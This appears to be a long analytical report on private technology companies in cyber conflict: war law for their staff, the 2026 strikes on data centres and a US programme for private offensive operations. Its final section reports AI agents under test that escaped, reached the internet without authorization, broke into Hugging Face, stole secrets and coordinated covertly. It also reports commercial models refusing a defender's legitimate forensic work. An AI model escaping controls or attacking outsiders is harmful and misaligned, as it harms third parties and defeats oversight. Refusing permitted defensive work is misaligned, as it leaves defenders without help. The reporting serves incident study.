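The guidance doesn't bind states. But the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts generally agreed with the three conditions. The table applies them to three employees of a technology company.

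| What the employee does | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patches a civilian hospital's computers | No military harm | No such harm to cause | None; the aim is to protect patients | Keeps protection |
| Blocks an enemy attack on an army network | The enemy's operation fails | The block itself defeats it | Yes, if the employee knows whose attack it is | Probably loses protection while doing it |
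| Sends an artillery unit the coordinates for a planned strike | The strike destroys its target | Integral part of the strike | Yes | Loses protection while doing it |

The second result applies even though the employee only defends. The ICRC's guidance says that clearing the enemy's mines reaches the threshold of harm, and removing the enemy's malware from an army's computers is much the same. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, distinguishes cases by what the company is defending. Sharing information about threats to protect civilian objects isn't direct participation, but sharing it to protect a military objective might be.

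Routine work for an army carries less legal risk than fighting off an attack. The guidance treats making weapons and supplying fuel or electricity as indirect help, because they only build up an army's capacity. General maintenance of army computers and supplying an internet connection probably count as indirect help too. A SpaceX employee who keeps Starlink running for all its users is therefore in a safer legal position than one who helps a drone crew carry out a particular attack.

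The Microsoft engineers who wrote the update against the FoxBlade malware probably kept their legal protection from attack too. A Russian lawyer could argue that they directly defeated a military operation. But it would be hard to show that they designed the update to help Ukraine's army, because they were protecting government agencies and infrastructure operators, and the update went to Defender users generally.

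Employees who defend a power company may not know whether they are fighting criminals or a foreign army, or whether that army regards the grid as a military objective. Greipl and colleagues leave open whether such work could count as direct participation in hostilities. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that the employees are still protected from attack.

Lawyers also disagree about how long the loss of protection lasts. Under the ICRC's guidance, an engineer who blocks attacks on an army network regains protection afterwards. Critics call this a "revolving door" and say that people who take part repeatedly should remain targets until they stop for good. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the US Defense Department, which weighs a wider range of factors in its manual. Under that approach, people can lose protection if they contribute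 substantially to an enemy's ability to keep fighting. A company can't choose which interpretation the enemy will follow, so it would be safer to plan for the broader one.

### When an army may attack a data centre

A building can be a lawful target even if the people inside aren't. Lawyers widely agree that an army may bomb an ammunition factory, although its workers keep their civilian protection. The attack must be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects, including the workers' likely deaths, isn't excessive compared with the military advantage.

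A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a contract between the owner and an army isn't enough, because the building itself must serve the army. A centre that processes military intelligence meets the first condition, but one that holds only the personnel files of civilian park rangers does not, even if a defence department owns the files.

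The question became urgent on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. Moffet and Travers (2026) report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that this was believed to be the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company. The attacks disrupted banking and food-delivery apps, and the Emirati centres still weren't working normally eleven days later.

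*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the attacks on data centres by saying that the centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state television instead said that the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres". That purpose would make the attacks unlawful, because an army has to establish that something is a military objective before attacking it.

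No public evidence shows that any army was using the three centres. The US Defense Department normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so it's unlikely to have stored its most sensitive data there. Vincent Boulanin, an expert quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), thought the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious but also finds that the public record doesn't show the target was lawful. On the available evidence, Iran hasn't justified the attacks. But armies rarely reveal where they keep their data, so outsiders may never be able to check.

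Backup copies complicate the second test. Greipl and colleagues point out that data traffic can switch to another route almost immediately, so an attacker may struggle to show that destroying one site offers a definite advantage. *Just Security*'s lawyers think destroying a site usually does offer a definite advantage, but a small one if the army's data survives elsewhere. A small advantage can't justify much civilian harm, so on either view, storing copies in several places makes an attack harder to justify. The copies also need to be far apart. According to Abuwasel, Iran's attacks badly affected two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the Emirates at the same time.

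The greatest disagreement is about buildings that armies and civilians share. Suppose an army uses 50 of a data centre's 1,000 servers, and a missile would destroy all 1,000. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so the attacker doesn't have to count the loss of the other 950 servers. The ICRC thinks the attacker must weigh that loss and look for a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against the army's 50 servers. Under both views, the attacker must count harm to people in the building and to civilian property nearby.

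Lawyers also dispute whether data counts as an object. If it doesn't, an attacker could wipe a country's population register without counting the lost records as damage, though it would still have to consider any deaths or injuries it expected to follow. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that if data does count, and military data can therefore be a lawful target, an army might destroy a building to get at it.

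SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. That rule would protect civilians better, but armies could then put their most important systems in data centres and claim immunity for them. Few governments are likely to accept a rule that their enemies could exploit.

### Threats from Russia and Iran

In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. He was partly right about the law. Whether a satellite is a military objective depends on what it does for an army, not on who owns it, so a commercial satellite that guides an army's drones can be one. But retaliation isn't a lawful reason to attack a civilian object.

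Iran's threats were broader. Ten days after the attacks on Amazon, the Iranian news agency Tasnim issued a warning about American companies, according to SMEX. Asia Society reports a statement that named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Oracle. The list doesn't meet the legal test, because most of these companies' offices and servers have nothing to do with the war. Their employees in the region still have reason to think that Iran may not make that distinction.

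### When the home government is responsible

The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but didn't turn them into a treaty. Under Article 8, private conduct counts as a state's own if the people involved acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

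Lawyers disagree about how much control makes a state responsible for a private group's actions. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" over the particular act. In 1986 it refused on that basis to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed. For organized armed groups, the ICRC prefers a test of "overall control", which a state meets by helping to plan and supervise a group's military operations. Under either test, money and equipment alone aren't enough. A software company isn't an armed group, so a state would probably be responsible only for a particular operation that it instructed the company to carry out or that it controlled.

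Schroeder found that companies helped Ukraine in the early months largely without a request from an allied government, so most of that work was not attributable to the United States. The White House asked whether Microsoft would share details of FoxBlade with other countries, but Microsoft could have refused. In the British aid programme, Ukrainian agencies assigned the tasks, so Ukraine is more likely than Britain to be responsible for what the security companies did. An operation that US officials approve in writing under the August 2026 programme would be much easier to attribute to the United States.

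A state is responsible only if the conduct also breaks one of its international obligations. If the United States had ordered Microsoft to remove malware from Ukrainian computers with Ukraine's consent, it would probably not have broken international law. The legal risk is much greater if a company damages servers in Russia. Even if a company acts alone, its government must take feasible steps to stop civilians under its authority from violating humanitarian law, so the United States couldn't ignore an American company that was attacking Russian hospitals.

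### Can a neutral country let its companies help?

A neutral state can usually let its companies help defend a country at war. Hague Convention V of 1907 doesn't require a neutral state to stop private companies from exporting weapons to a country at war, or from carrying its messages over their telegraph and telephone lines. Since a neutral state can allow weapons sales, it can presumably also let its companies provide antivirus software.

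Cloud services are harder to classify. A neutral state may not let a country at war use its territory as a base for military operations, and the Tallinn Manual applies a similar rule to computer infrastructure. Storing a tax register is clearly different from conducting a war. But if a company processes live targeting data on servers in a neutral country, the opposing side could argue that the company is doing much more than carrying messages. The treaty covers telegraph lines and predates cloud computing.

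The Convention also requires neutral states to apply any restrictions on exports or communications equally to both sides. Western governments restricted exports to Russia while helping Ukraine. They can argue that neutral states may favour the victim of aggression, a theory called qualified neutrality, but some lawyers reject it. The companies' help was a small part of this dispute, because these governments were also sending Ukraine weapons.

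### Why independence protects the government but not the company

A company that refuses government direction shields its government from legal responsibility for the company's acts, because whether an act is attributed to a state depends on who directed it. Refusing does not make the company's employees any safer, because their protection from attack depends on what their acts do to the enemy.

Suppose an American company, on its own initiative, sends an engineer to Kyiv to block Russian attacks on an army network. The United States isn't responsible for her work. Russia could probably treat her as a lawful target while she does it. It could also prosecute her under its own law if it captured her, because civilians don't have the immunity that soldiers have for lawful acts of war. If Ukraine enlisted her, she would gain that immunity, but Russia could then attack her even when she was off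 duty.

Working from another country protects an employee better than the company's independence does. If she did the same work from Seattle, an armed attack on her would be an attack on American territory, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. Moving government data to servers abroad gave Ukraine the same legal protection, as well as physical safety. Neither the law nor distance protects the company from hackers.

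### What companies can do

The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts* describes ICRC advice that companies monitor how customers use their communications, cloud and security services in wartime. Greipl and colleagues add that companies should train staff in the law and assess the risks to employees and customers. A company should also tell an engineer about those risks before assigning her to defend an army network. Governments should avoid involving civilians in such work where they can, and otherwise should enlist them or at least explain the dangers.

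The most important advice is to separate the systems that armies use from those that civilians use. If both run in the same building but on separate servers, an enemy hacker can attack the military servers alone, but a missile would probably destroy both. Protecting the civilian servers from missiles therefore requires separate buildings, which are expensive and may have to be ready before a war starts. A company could still use what it learns about malware in one building to protect customers in the other. The military building would be easier to identify and attack, but fewer civilians would depend on it.

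Greipl and colleagues say it isn't settled whether the law requires this separation. Countries at war must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that an army could raise legal concerns simply by running military systems on a cloud that civilians share. A forthcoming document on humanitarian law and digital technology will give more detailed guidance. It draws on consultations with more than 100 states and other participants, according to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026).

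## Should governments direct private cyber operations?

A government should direct a private operation that breaks into other people's computers, because it can check the target against secret intelligence and will have to answer to other countries if something goes wrong. Governments have much less reason to direct defensive work that companies can already do lawfully. US policy now roughly follows this division. On 12 August 2026, President Trump ordered a programme that lets companies hack foreign criminals if federal officials approve each operation. The order left companies' other lawful defensive work alone.

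### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Who favours it | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies act alone within existing law | The company, though a judge must approve the seizure of other people's property | Microsoft and Google, judging by what they do | A court order can't force a host in Russia to cooperate |
| Companies and agencies coordinate voluntarily | Each decides for itself | The FBI, and White House officials in March 2026 | Either side can keep its plans secret |
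| The state licenses private operators | The licence holder, within the terms of the licence | Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett | The operator may put profit first |
| The state directs each operation | Officials, often on a company's proposal | The Trump administration since August 2026 | Approval takes time and depends on foreign policy |

Microsoft uses the first two at once, because it picks its own targets and often tells the police about them. The FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, wants to turn occasional joint work with companies into lasting operational partnerships. The bureau also offers optional help. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* describes a 90-day campaign, begun on 30 November 2026, in which all 55 field offices advise companies and local governments on their defences.

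### From hack-back to letters of marque

The older debate in Washington was about whether victims of cyberattacks should be free to strike back. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have allowed this in some cases, but Congress never passed it. More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the government licences that once allowed private shipowners to capture enemy vessels and their goods. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them.

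In July 2026 Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act in the Senate, and Burchett introduced a companion bill in the House. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) quotes Lee's promise that participants would be "splitting the profits with the federal government". The bill was not advancing when the White House announced its own programme four weeks later.

Giving companies a share of what they seize would be a strong incentive, but it would work badly against cybercrime. The ships that privateers captured belonged to the enemy, whereas much of the money in a ransomware gang's cryptocurrency wallet belongs to its victims, who will want it back. Companies paid this way would also prefer to target richer gangs, even if a poorer gang was attacking more hospitals.

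### How the White House changed its position

Citing people who described a draft of the national cyber strategy, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the White House planned to enlist companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers (Insurance Journal, *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive*, 2025). The final strategy, published in March 2026, promised to "unleash the private sector" and give companies incentives to find and disrupt hostile hackers' networks. That promise could have meant anything from sharing more data to hacking for hire.

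Officials quickly denied that the strategy meant hacking for hire. Thomas Lind, a senior adviser at the Office of the National Cyber Director, told a conference in Prague that it meant neither hack-back nor letters of marque. "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," he said, according to The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation*. On the same day in Washington, his boss, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted companies to share what they could see of the enemy and wasn't talking about them "engaging in cyber offensive campaigns".

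Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that some industry executives didn't believe these denials and predicted in April that the government would end up hiring companies to support its cyber operations. They were right. Lind's denial is still true in a narrow sense, because the August memorandum doesn't let companies attack on their own authority or give them a share of what they seize. But the programme does have companies conducting offensive operations, which contradicts Cairncross's denial.

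Supporters of the programme say the government can't keep up with cybercrime alone. Hardy cites the commentator Tom Uren, who argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the National Security Agency and Cyber Command have other priorities. A White House spokeswoman told Defense One that foreign cybercrime groups had stolen more than $20 billion from Americans in the previous year.

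### From a company's proposal to an operation

The programme belongs to the National Coordination Center, a federal body that coordinates law enforcement against international crime. Two directors run it, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The White House memorandum sets out a process with roughly these steps:

1. A company applies, and officials vet its technical skill, its record in cyber operations, its staff and its buildings. If they accept it, it signs a contract with one of the two departments.
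2. The company collects leads. It may make commercial agreements to receive them from private clients and from federal, state and local agencies, but it has to disclose these agreements to the Center.
3. It proposes an operation on a standard form. A surveillance operation secretly enters a computer system to gather information, while an effects operation disrupts, manipulates or destroys systems or data.
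4. Officials check that the target is eligible and that the operation won't interfere with the work of the police, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or the State and Treasury departments. If it affects an American, the Justice Department checks whether it needs a warrant.
5. The two directors review the proposal and, if they agree to it, send the company written approval and instructions.
6. The company carries out the operation under government supervision. If it finds that it has hit an American's computer by mistake, or has otherwise gone beyond the approval, it must stop and report this immediately.

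The fourth step includes deconfliction, which a classified annex governs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the checks should take or which agency takes priority if two of them want different things from the same server.

The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. These limits don't mention purely financial damage. The ban on likely injuries also depends on what officials know. They could approve shutting down a hijacked server because nobody has discovered that it belongs to a clinic.

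The departments may require a company to put at least $1 million into a bond or escrow account, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) describes this security as compulsory, but the memorandum leaves the decision to the departments. The White House wants both large and small companies to join, but the sum, though trivial for Microsoft, would be a serious obstacle for a start-up.

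Requiring a proven record will also reduce the number of companies that qualify. Since US law has prohibited companies from hacking on their own behalf, those with the most relevant experience have probably worked for the military or the intelligence agencies. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* notes that private contractors have long supported government cyber operations. The programme may therefore mainly give existing contractors a new customer, rather than bring in the companies that defended Ukraine.

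### Which hackers are eligible

A company may target any foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or US interests, unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under such a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

CSIS interprets the rule as forbidding operations against any group associated with a state. Clarke and colleagues think it could allow operations against criminals who receive state support, and the word "wholly" favours their interpretation. Under that interpretation, the Russian cybercrime group Evil Corp would probably be an eligible target. The US Treasury has said that its alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets, worked for Russia's security service, the FSB, and took on projects for the state, while his organization also attacked victims for money.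 On that description, Evil Corp isn't wholly state-run, but an operation against it might also disrupt something the FSB was doing.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, sees an advantage in this ambiguity. He told Defense One that Russia would have to "either acknowledge a relationship or let the group take the damage". He also warned that the consequences would be much greater if a company accidentally hit Russian intelligence officers. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm that studies such groups, expects some mistakes. Companies lack the government's secret intelligence, and agencies can share only part of it.

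The programme excludes the Russian, Chinese and North Korean government hackers that Microsoft has been pursuing through American courts since 2016. Hardy objects that it therefore leaves out the hackers who do the most damage. The exclusion still makes sense for operations that break into foreign systems, because a private attack on another country's military or intelligence service could start a dangerous confrontation. Taking a domain away from those hackers through an American registry carries less risk, and companies can keep doing that without joining the programme.

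### The programme's progress by December 2026

The memorandum gave officials 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and hadn't settled how to pay or protect companies. By early December neither department appeared to have published procedures or named a participating company. They may have finished the procedures in secret, since the memorandum doesn't require them to publish anything.

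The White House was also reorganizing its own cyber staff. According to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), Trump removed Cairncross in November and nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was filling in. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* adds that the National Cyber Director's office will become part of a new structure under two White House councils. The directors of the hacking programme must send that office their first report by 8 February 2027, when it may have a new head and a different position in the White House structure.

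Which companies join could depend on the financial rewards. Hardy sees no clear financial incentive in the memorandum and doubts that it will attract the talent it needs. Companies might earn some income from private clients, since the memorandum lets them make commercial agreements with them. A bank that had lost money to a gang could perhaps pay a company to investigate the gang and propose an operation against it. That would help fund the work, but it would also give banks more influence over the choice of targets than victims who can't afford to pay would have.

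### What companies can do without direction

Google announced a disruption unit in August 2025 and said it was looking for "legal and ethical" ways to use it. In January 2026 it reported taking down a proxy network that hackers used to hide the source of their traffic by routing it through other people's devices. Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers* reports that Google had court approval. Like Microsoft in its botnet cases, Google didn't need the government to choose the target.

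Mondaq argues that American courts probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve effective operations, and that the new programme could be more efficient. The claim about speed is doubtful, since Microsoft got its restraining order in the Amadey and StealC case a day after filing its complaint.

A hosting company in Russia can ignore an American court order, but a government-directed operation could still get into its server. Government direction therefore makes the most sense where no court or cooperative host can help.

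Independent companies can also continue when the government would rather wait. In 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, briefly paused Cyber Command's operations against Russia while the administration was pursuing talks on Ukraine, a Republican congressman confirmed. The State Department will help coordinate the new programme, and Chris Painter, a former US cyber diplomat, expects diplomatic talks like these to affect which operations go ahead. A pause can have good diplomatic reasons, but if every company needed the government's permission to act, victims of Russian ransomware could lose protection for reasons unrelated to the gang that attacked them.

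Fair Observer reports that China also updated its National Defense Mobilization Law, which covers the mobilization of civilian people and resources, 16 days after Trump's memorandum and for the first time since 2010. A national law normally takes much longer than 16 days to draft, so the timing doesn't show that China was responding to the United States. The two measures also differ, because American companies volunteer for Trump's programme, whereas a mobilization law lets the state call civilians up. Even so, if both governments treat technology companies as part of their national cyber forces, foreign customers will have more reason to distrust those companies.

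### Hitting the wrong computer

Criminals often work through other people's machines, and the memorandum doesn't make clear how far a company may go to reach the criminals. In *Is this hack-back or cyber letters-of-marque?*, cybersect asks whether a company could break into an innocent data centre that hosts a criminal's computers.

Painter told Defense One that the best version of the programme would be tightly controlled, with the government selecting targets using intelligence from companies and its own agencies. CSIS wants officials to give companies a list of permitted targets. A list would help settle whether a gang is eligible, but the gang may rent a server it shares with a school. The written approval should therefore identify the machine, who else depends on it and how the company would undo any damage. Officials could also prefer reversible measures, such as blocking a server's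 traffic, over deleting its contents.

Written approval offers less protection if an AI system carries out the operation. The law firm Crowell warns that autonomous tools could exceed the approved limits faster than people can supervise them. The duty to stop after a mistake is of little use if the tool enters 50 other computers before an engineer notices. A company could reduce this risk by blocking the tool from connecting to any address not listed in the approval.

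### Foreign law and retaliation

A US official can't authorize someone to break German law. If a Russian gang rents a server in Frankfurt, an American engineer who hacks into it could face a German investigation even if her company followed the US government's instructions exactly. The memorandum requires the programme to respect the international obligations of the United States, but that wouldn't protect her in a German court. The best response is to ask the German police to seize the server. The programme could then reserve hacking for servers in countries whose authorities won't help. The engineer would mainly have to avoid travelling to those countries.

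Helping the government can also make a company a target. Painter warned that companies could "paint the target on themselves" if their part in an operation became known, and an adversary could expose it. CSIS reports that companies especially worry that drug cartels, which the administration counts among transnational criminal organizations, would retaliate against their staff. A firm that joined to fight ransomware might not want to act against cartels, which can find its employees at home.

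CSIS recommends that the Justice Department and the FBI prepare to protect participating companies' employees online and physically. Making an enemy of one more gang may not change much for a large technology company, but a 20-person start-up is more vulnerable. It should be able to refuse a particular target without losing its place in the programme.

### Who profits and who pays for mistakes

Aaron Turner, a security expert quoted in IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026), thinks the programme could let talented people form a start-up, win a government contract and earn money from work previously limited largely to big contractors. More competition could lower prices and bring in new skills. But a company that earns money from each operation has a reason to propose as many as possible and to exaggerate how dangerous each gang is.

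The government says officials will make the decision and review each company at least once a year. This helps only if officials can check the company's evidence independently. Paying for investigators' time would also be safer than paying for each operation, because the company would earn the same if it concluded that a target was a mistake.

Liability is harder to resolve. Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations* notes that the programme rests on executive action alone and gives companies no new legal protection. The Mondaq article on the "license to hack" finds that even if the law-enforcement exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects a company from prosecution, it doesn't protect the company from civil lawsuits over damage to bystanders. If prosecutors charge a gang member, defence lawyers might also demand information about the company's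 tools and staff. Jake Williams, another expert quoted by IANS, expects liability to become a problem "when legal authorities evaporate".

The $1 million security wouldn't solve this. A company forfeits it for breaking its contract, so a company that followed an approved plan based on bad intelligence would presumably keep the money. The memorandum also doesn't reserve any of it for people whose computers the company damaged. The bonds in Microsoft's civil cases were much smaller, but they could cover losses from a wrongful order.

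CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. That would make companies easier to recruit, but it could leave an innocent business harmed by an operation with nobody to sue. A fairer law would make the government pay for damage from operations it approved, and make the company pay if it exceeded the approval. Officials would then have a financial reason to check targets carefully, and companies would know the risk they were taking.

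A security company that joins may also lose its customers' trust. Customers let it collect telemetry so that it can protect them. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fair Observer that using the same data for intelligence monitoring and attacks would be detrimental. Customers in Europe may be particularly reluctant to send data to a company that also hacks for the US government. The company could separate the two businesses and ask for permission before it uses a customer's data in a proposal, but foreign customers would have to trust that it had done so.

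### Would direction improve coordination?

In principle, a central office makes it much easier to avoid conflicts between operations. Suppose six agencies and ten companies all pursue ransomware gangs. Checking plans with each other directly would require 16 × 15 ÷ 2 = 120 connections, while going through one office would require only 16. The office can also tell a company to stay away from a server without revealing that an intelligence agency is watching it.

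That advantage depends on everybody using the office, but the memorandum covers only operations inside the programme. Microsoft and Google can still bring a lawsuit without telling the National Coordination Center. Officials have to check only the operations of federal bodies, not those of the European police forces that have led some of the biggest botnet takedowns. The confusion of 2020, when Microsoft and Cyber Command went after Trickbot within weeks of each other, could therefore happen again, and could happen more often with more companies allowed to attack.

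The central office could also become too slow. CSIS warns that working out whether a gang is criminal or state-run could take months, and the chance to act might have passed by then. Daniel said he knew of no precedent for coordinating government decisions and private operations in near real time. As with Trickbot, the longer officials take to consider each server, the more servers will be running at any moment, however quickly the company acts afterwards.

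Officials could avoid this by approving a campaign against one gang for, say, 30 days, with firm limits on methods and the kinds of machines a company may enter. The company would report each new server and could act on it if officials did not object within an hour. Microsoft's long-running cases against state hackers use a similar arrangement, in which a Court Monitor oversees new seizures under an existing order. The memorandum requires written approval of every "package", but it seems a package could cover more than one server.

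Companies outside the programme need a simpler process. Before a seizure, Microsoft could send the Center its list of addresses and ask whether seizing any of them would interfere with a government operation. The Center would have a day to reply, and if it didn't, Microsoft could still go to court. Microsoft would have to trust officials with its plans, and a request to wait might reveal that somebody else was watching the server. But a short delay would do much less harm than ruining an investigation, and the company would still decide whom to defend.

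## Who detected and stopped the AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026?

In the best-documented case, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected the AI agents attacking it and removed them from its systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agents but didn't realize until a week later that they had attacked another company. Hugging Face could protect its own machines, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off.

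An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human help. Developers were testing most of the agents in the 2026 cases, often for hacking skill, when the agents escaped their closed test environments. Nobody had told them to attack outsiders. They were like a rogue AI in that they pursued goals their developers hadn't authorized and got around the developers' controls, but there is little sign that they made a sustained effort to avoid being shut down.

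### What Hugging Face saw and did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and its GPT-5.6 Sol model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, after working out that it might host material about the test. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

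According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's security tools flagged some of this activity, but nobody gave the signals a high enough priority or connected them while the attack was under way. About 44% of the agents' recorded actions took place on Saturday, 11 July. By Monday the company had recognized the intrusion and cut the agents' network access. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after they first extracted internal data.

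Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with the discovery. The company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen passwords and keys, and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

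Hugging Face might not have been able to stop the attack at full strength. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face cut the agents off, although some were still active the next day.

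To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face then needed to feed thousands of the attackers' commands to an AI model. The leading commercial models it tried blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. According to noze, these models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company finished the analysis in hours and said such work would usually take days. The stolen passwords in the logs never left its systems.

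Ukraine had learned that a defender's options in an emergency can depend on a supplier's decisions. Hugging Face had the same problem with an automatic filter that nobody had aimed at it and whose decisions it couldn't quickly appeal. A developer could reduce the problem by vetting security teams in advance and giving them a version of its model with fewer restrictions. But a hacker who stole one of those accounts would get the same version, so a defender would still be wise to have its own model ready.

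Hugging Face also obtained evidence from outside its network, according to its technical account of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had been using a customer's machine at another cloud company as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". Those logs helped it reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Under US law, reading the logs was safe if the machine's owner or the customer agreed. Without permission, doing so would have come close to the hacking back that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids, even though the agents were using the machine to attack Hugging Face at the time.

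The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face says that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, and left its public models and software packages alone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker who wanted to cause damage could have done much more with the same access.

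### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on an internal system. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network after the Hugging Face attack. They had read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys, before staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. By then agents had been able to reach the internet for eleven days.

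Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the agents had left behind, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but the companies needed to compare their evidence to be sure the incident was the same.

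| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected the agents' activity | By 13 July | 19 July, though staff had seen earlier signs since late May |
| Contained it | 13 July, on its own systems | 19 to 29 July, first the tests and then the models |
| Learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 20 July | 20 July |
| Told the public | 16 July | 21 July |

OpenAI publicly disclosed that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had until then described the model as unknown. OpenAI deserves some credit for its speed, but by then it had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had announced the attack, involved the police and knew the name of the server.

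Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported on 24 July, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI hadn't noticed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. An OpenAI spokeswoman said their article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't name any. OpenAI's own report, a month later, largely confirms the sequence of events. The main difference is that the reporters dated the companies' first contact to around 20 July, perhaps because their sources didn't count the customer inquiry of the 17th.

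Switching off the agents took longer than stopping a test. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last version it has reported, even though it had full legal and physical control of these models and no agent was reported to be hiding from it.

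### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI could have acted before Hugging Face was attacked. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents, though the agents were supposed to be working alone. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym hacking test. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. They may have been less alarmed because the agents were supposed to behave like hackers in the test.

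On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, repaired it and reported the flaw to the service's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May.

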